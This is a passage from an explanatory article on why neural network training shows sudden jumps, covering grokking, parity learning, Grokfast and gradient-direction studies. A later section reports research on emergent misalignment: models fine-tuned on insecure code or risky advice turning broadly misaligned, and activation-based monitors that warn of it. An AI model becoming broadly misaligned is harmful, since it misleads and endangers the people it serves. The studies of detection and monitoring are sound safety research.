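|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general solution had therefore been forming for about 8,000 steps before the test loss dropped. During the drop, weight decay was mainly removing the memorised answers.

The updates at the jump may contain little new information from the data. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) examined grokking on two other tasks, one with nested brackets and one that turns commands into actions. It split each AdamW update into a gradient part and a weight-decay part. Before grokking, the gradient provided 98% of the squared movement along the main direction of recent updates on the first task and 89% on the second. At grokking, those shares fell to 5% and 0.2%. Trying to decode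 the concept from that direction at the jump would therefore mostly show the effect of weight decay, which shrinks the weights.

Grokking runs often contain sudden spikes in the training loss, so a single disruptive step might still trigger the change. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) repeated Nanda and colleagues' set-up with five optimizers, some designed to dampen the spikes. All 15 runs with weight decay grokked, after 11,400 to 21,900 steps, and smaller spikes did not consistently delay it. But the dampening was unreliable, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out a role for the spikes.

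Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network before they could know which five frequencies their progress measures should track, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come. Someone with only the checkpoint from step 5,000 would have had a much harder time recognising the general solution.

### A small bias towards the right inputs

Parity functions such as x₁x₂x₃, which have no staircase of simpler terms leading to them, also produce sudden jumps. Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of networks to compute the product of k out of n inputs, each +1 or −1 (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022). Most of the networks stayed near chance for a long time and then improved rapidly.

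To see where the signal comes from, consider a neuron that is active when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Apart from its sign, the gradient for the weight on input xᵢ is the average of:

target × xᵢ × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not)

Suppose the target is x₁x₂. The gradient for each weight depends on how strongly the target times that weight's input correlates with the neuron being active. For x₁, this product is x₂, because x₁² is always 1. For an irrelevant input such as x₅, it is x₁x₂x₅. If all the weights start at 1, the neuron is active when most inputs are +1. A single input correlates with that majority much more strongly than a product of three inputs does, so the gradient is larger for the relevant weights.

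With 101 inputs, the average push is about 0.04 for the two relevant weights and 0.0004 in size for the others. One example typically contributes noise of about 0.7, so in a batch of 32 the noise is three times as large as the push on the relevant weights. If the weights hardly move over 100 batches, averaging those batches reduces the noise to about a third of that push.

As in the other one-step proofs, a large enough batch makes the push toward the right inputs visible in one step. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn the parity of k of its n inputs, for even k, with batches of around n^k examples. They note that the right inputs emerge in a single step at that batch size. In their experiments, networks learned parities over many small steps.

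A steady push doesn't explain why the error falls so abruptly. For that, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, each containing one relevant input. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If there are three of them, all equal to w, then:

rate of growth of w = w²

Starting from 1, w reaches 2 after 0.5 units of time, 4 after another 0.25 and 8 after another 0.125. More than half of the growth happens in the last seventh of that time. Barak and colleagues proved that, with many inputs and k of at least 3, such a network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of its training.

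In this case, steps near the jump move the relevant weights further than early steps do. But the gradients at those later steps are large only because earlier steps had already increased the other weights. In ordinary networks too, Barak and colleagues detected progress during the plateau by tracking the largest change in any weight from its starting value.

### Amplifying the slow part of the gradient

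If generalisation depends on pushes that persist over many steps, strengthening those pushes should make it happen sooner. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treated each weight's gradients as a signal over time, with a part that fluctuates quickly and a part that changes slowly. Before each update, they added a multiple of the slow part:

new gradient = current gradient + λ × average of the last w gradients

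The test used a two-layer transformer that learned multiplication modulo 97. The best settings were λ = 5 and w = 100.

| Gradient used for the update | Steps to 95% accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 39,890 |
| Slow part amplified throughout | 2,940 |
| Slow part amplified from step 500 | 1,920 |
| Only the slow part from step 500 | Did not converge |

With a small amount of weight decay as well, the network generalised about 50 times sooner than in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues also made grokking 22 times faster in a network that classified handwritten digits.

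These results support the idea that persistent pushes drive generalisation, but the slow part fails on its own, so the fast part can't be discarded as noise. An average of 100 past gradients is partly out of date, so without the current gradient the network may overshoot before the average changes direction.

Grokfast also changed the final weights, which ended up about one-sixteenth as far from their starting values as in ordinary training. The method therefore did more than speed the network along its usual path, so its success is only indirect evidence about which steps an ordinarily trained network learns from.

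Later work found Grokfast less dependable. Lee and colleagues had proposed a version that saves memory by keeping a running average instead of the last 100 gradients. *NeuralGrok* (2025) found this version unstable and sensitive to its settings, and it failed on the hardest of five arithmetic tasks, as ordinary training did. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) combined Grokfast with another method of speeding up grokking. At Grokfast's standard strength, none of the ten runs generalised. Lower strengths let some runs generalise but gave no additional speed-up. The paper attributes these results to the settings rather than a basic conflict between the methods.

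### What gradients show that updates hide

Lee and colleagues amplified the slow part of the gradient without identifying what it contained. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, looked for directions connected to the features a network learns. The networks were two-layer transformers trained on four arithmetic operations, again with remainders.

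Xu found the three directions that best summarised a rolling window of 20 gradients, then nudged the attention weights along each direction and measured the effect on the network's features. Xu's proxy for the features was how the score for the right answer depends on each part of the input. Each result is the effect of a nudge divided by the effect of a nudge in a random direction.

| Training | Directions from AdamW updates | Directions from gradients |
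|---|---|---|
| One operation per network | 3–9 | 110–330 |
| Four operations in one network | Below 1 | 20–45 |

A high score in the first row doesn't mean that one gradient contains the finished concept. On addition, a single gradient with no window scored 648, compared with 212 for a window of 20 and 140 for a window of 40. Xu calls the single-gradient result nearly tautological, because the gradient and the feature measure are calculated from the same derivatives.

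Xu's results give more weight to the second row. The network learned all four operations, yet directions taken from its updates affected the features less than random directions did. Computing a separate gradient for each operation recovered a strong connection to the features. This is evidence that gradients can show a connection that isn't visible in the applied updates, at least to someone who knows how to separate the tasks. But the comparison replaces updates with gradients and also separates the tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the connection was lost because of AdamW.

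Xu then tested whether the network needed these directions. The table shows when networks learning addition generalised, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the attention gradients | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| None | 3,358 |
| Remove the three gradient directions | 3,300 |
| Keep only those three directions | 1,525 |
| Keep only three random directions | 1,425 |

Removing the directions that Xu had found made almost no difference, and keeping only random ones worked as well as keeping Xu's, though Xu's are useful for detecting features. The test is limited because the other layers trained normally and Xu drew new random directions at every step, which let the attention weights move in thousands of directions over the run.

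A single update is also a poor indicator of when grokking happens. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) tried to detect a transition about 25 epochs wide from recent weight changes. With windows of 5 or 10 changes, the detector gave false alarms in all three control runs, which did not grok. With windows of 20 or 30, it detected the transition in all three grokking runs and gave no false alarms. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) similarly needed about 30 consecutive updates to distinguish directions other than the strongest from noise. The pattern across enough updates can also give advance warning of grokking. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) summarises results in which the warning came 600 to 1,700 steps before grokking.

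### When does a fine-tuned model become misaligned?

Emergent misalignment is a more practical test case because fine-tuning may take only a few dozen steps. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps of 128 examples each. They saved a checkpoint every few steps and compared each one with a model trained on secure code.

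Only two of the models became broadly misaligned in both of their runs. In the seven runs that showed the effect, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment came between steps 8 and 36. By then, the models had learned 93% of the narrow task on average. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment barely changed up to step 8 and then deteriorated sharply.

A checkpoint counted as safe if its alignment score was not significantly worse than the comparison model's. A gradual decline would also cross that threshold eventually, so the change may have begun before the crossing. The timing also depended on the training data. Models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average, when they had learned only about 39% of the task.

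Schreiber and Goldstein also describe a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, who broke down the overall change in a model's behaviour during fine-tuning. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of that change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A seemingly sudden switch to misalignment may therefore be a small, late part of a broader shift.

It is less clear whether the weights change direction before the behaviour does. In 2025, Turner and co-workers reported a sharp transition in a model fine-tuned with a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible kind. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it with a Qwen model of 14 billion weights and a dataset of risky financial advice. They measured how sharply the LoRA weights v turned at step t:

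turning = cosine between (v_{t+5} − v_t) and (v_{t−5} − v_t)

This measure is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. It spiked near step 200, but the spike didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. When Rao and colleagues trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the spike did not return. They conclude that turns in the weights don't reliably predict misalignment. However, they appear to have compared the turning of a rank-1 LoRA with the misalignment scores of a rank-32 one, so their failure to reproduce the earlier result is not decisive.

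Rao and colleagues also found that one sudden change in behaviour was largely an artefact of answer length. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, further training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

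Changes in activations may be a better early sign. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights every 10 steps. They measured how activations moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, extracted from each model before fine-tuning. They then trained a monitor to predict the share of misaligned answers from this movement.

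The monitor was tested on datasets it had not seen. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where misaligned answers passed 6%. Some of those alarms may have come at that same checkpoint, so this doesn't show that the internal change usually came first. The monitor needed all seven measurements to tell some runs apart, because the amount of movement wasn't enough on its own. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction, but one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%.

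### How a steady change can look sudden

A language model uses a function called softmax to turn its scores for possible next words into probabilities. Suppose the right word starts 5 points behind its only serious rival, and every training step improves its score by 0.01 relative to that rival. The last column of the table shows the chance of getting ten such words right in a row.

| Step | Lead over the rival | Probability of the right word | Ten right in a row |
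|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 250 | −2.5 | 7.6% | 0% |
| 500 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 750 | 2.5 | 92% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 94% |

If the model always picks the most likely word, its answer changes from wrong to right in a single step, just after step 500. But that step contributed only as much as each of the others. Skipping it, or any of the 500 before it, would delay the change by one step.

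*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after following a small language model step by step. Some words became the model's preferred answer in a sharp jump and others by gradual drift, but both were smooth crossings of the same softmax threshold. Tests of misalignment add another threshold. Rao and colleagues, for instance, counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100, so a gradual decline from 90 to 35 would not have registered.

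A sudden change in behaviour could therefore come from equal contributions from every step, from accelerating growth like the parity network's, or from one decisive update. Researchers can test for a decisive update by changing the batches and seeing whether the jump happens at a different time. Barak and colleagues trained copies of a network from the same starting weights on different random batches. The copies learned the parity at similar times, while networks with different starting weights varied much more. In those runs, the jump did not depend on any particular batch.
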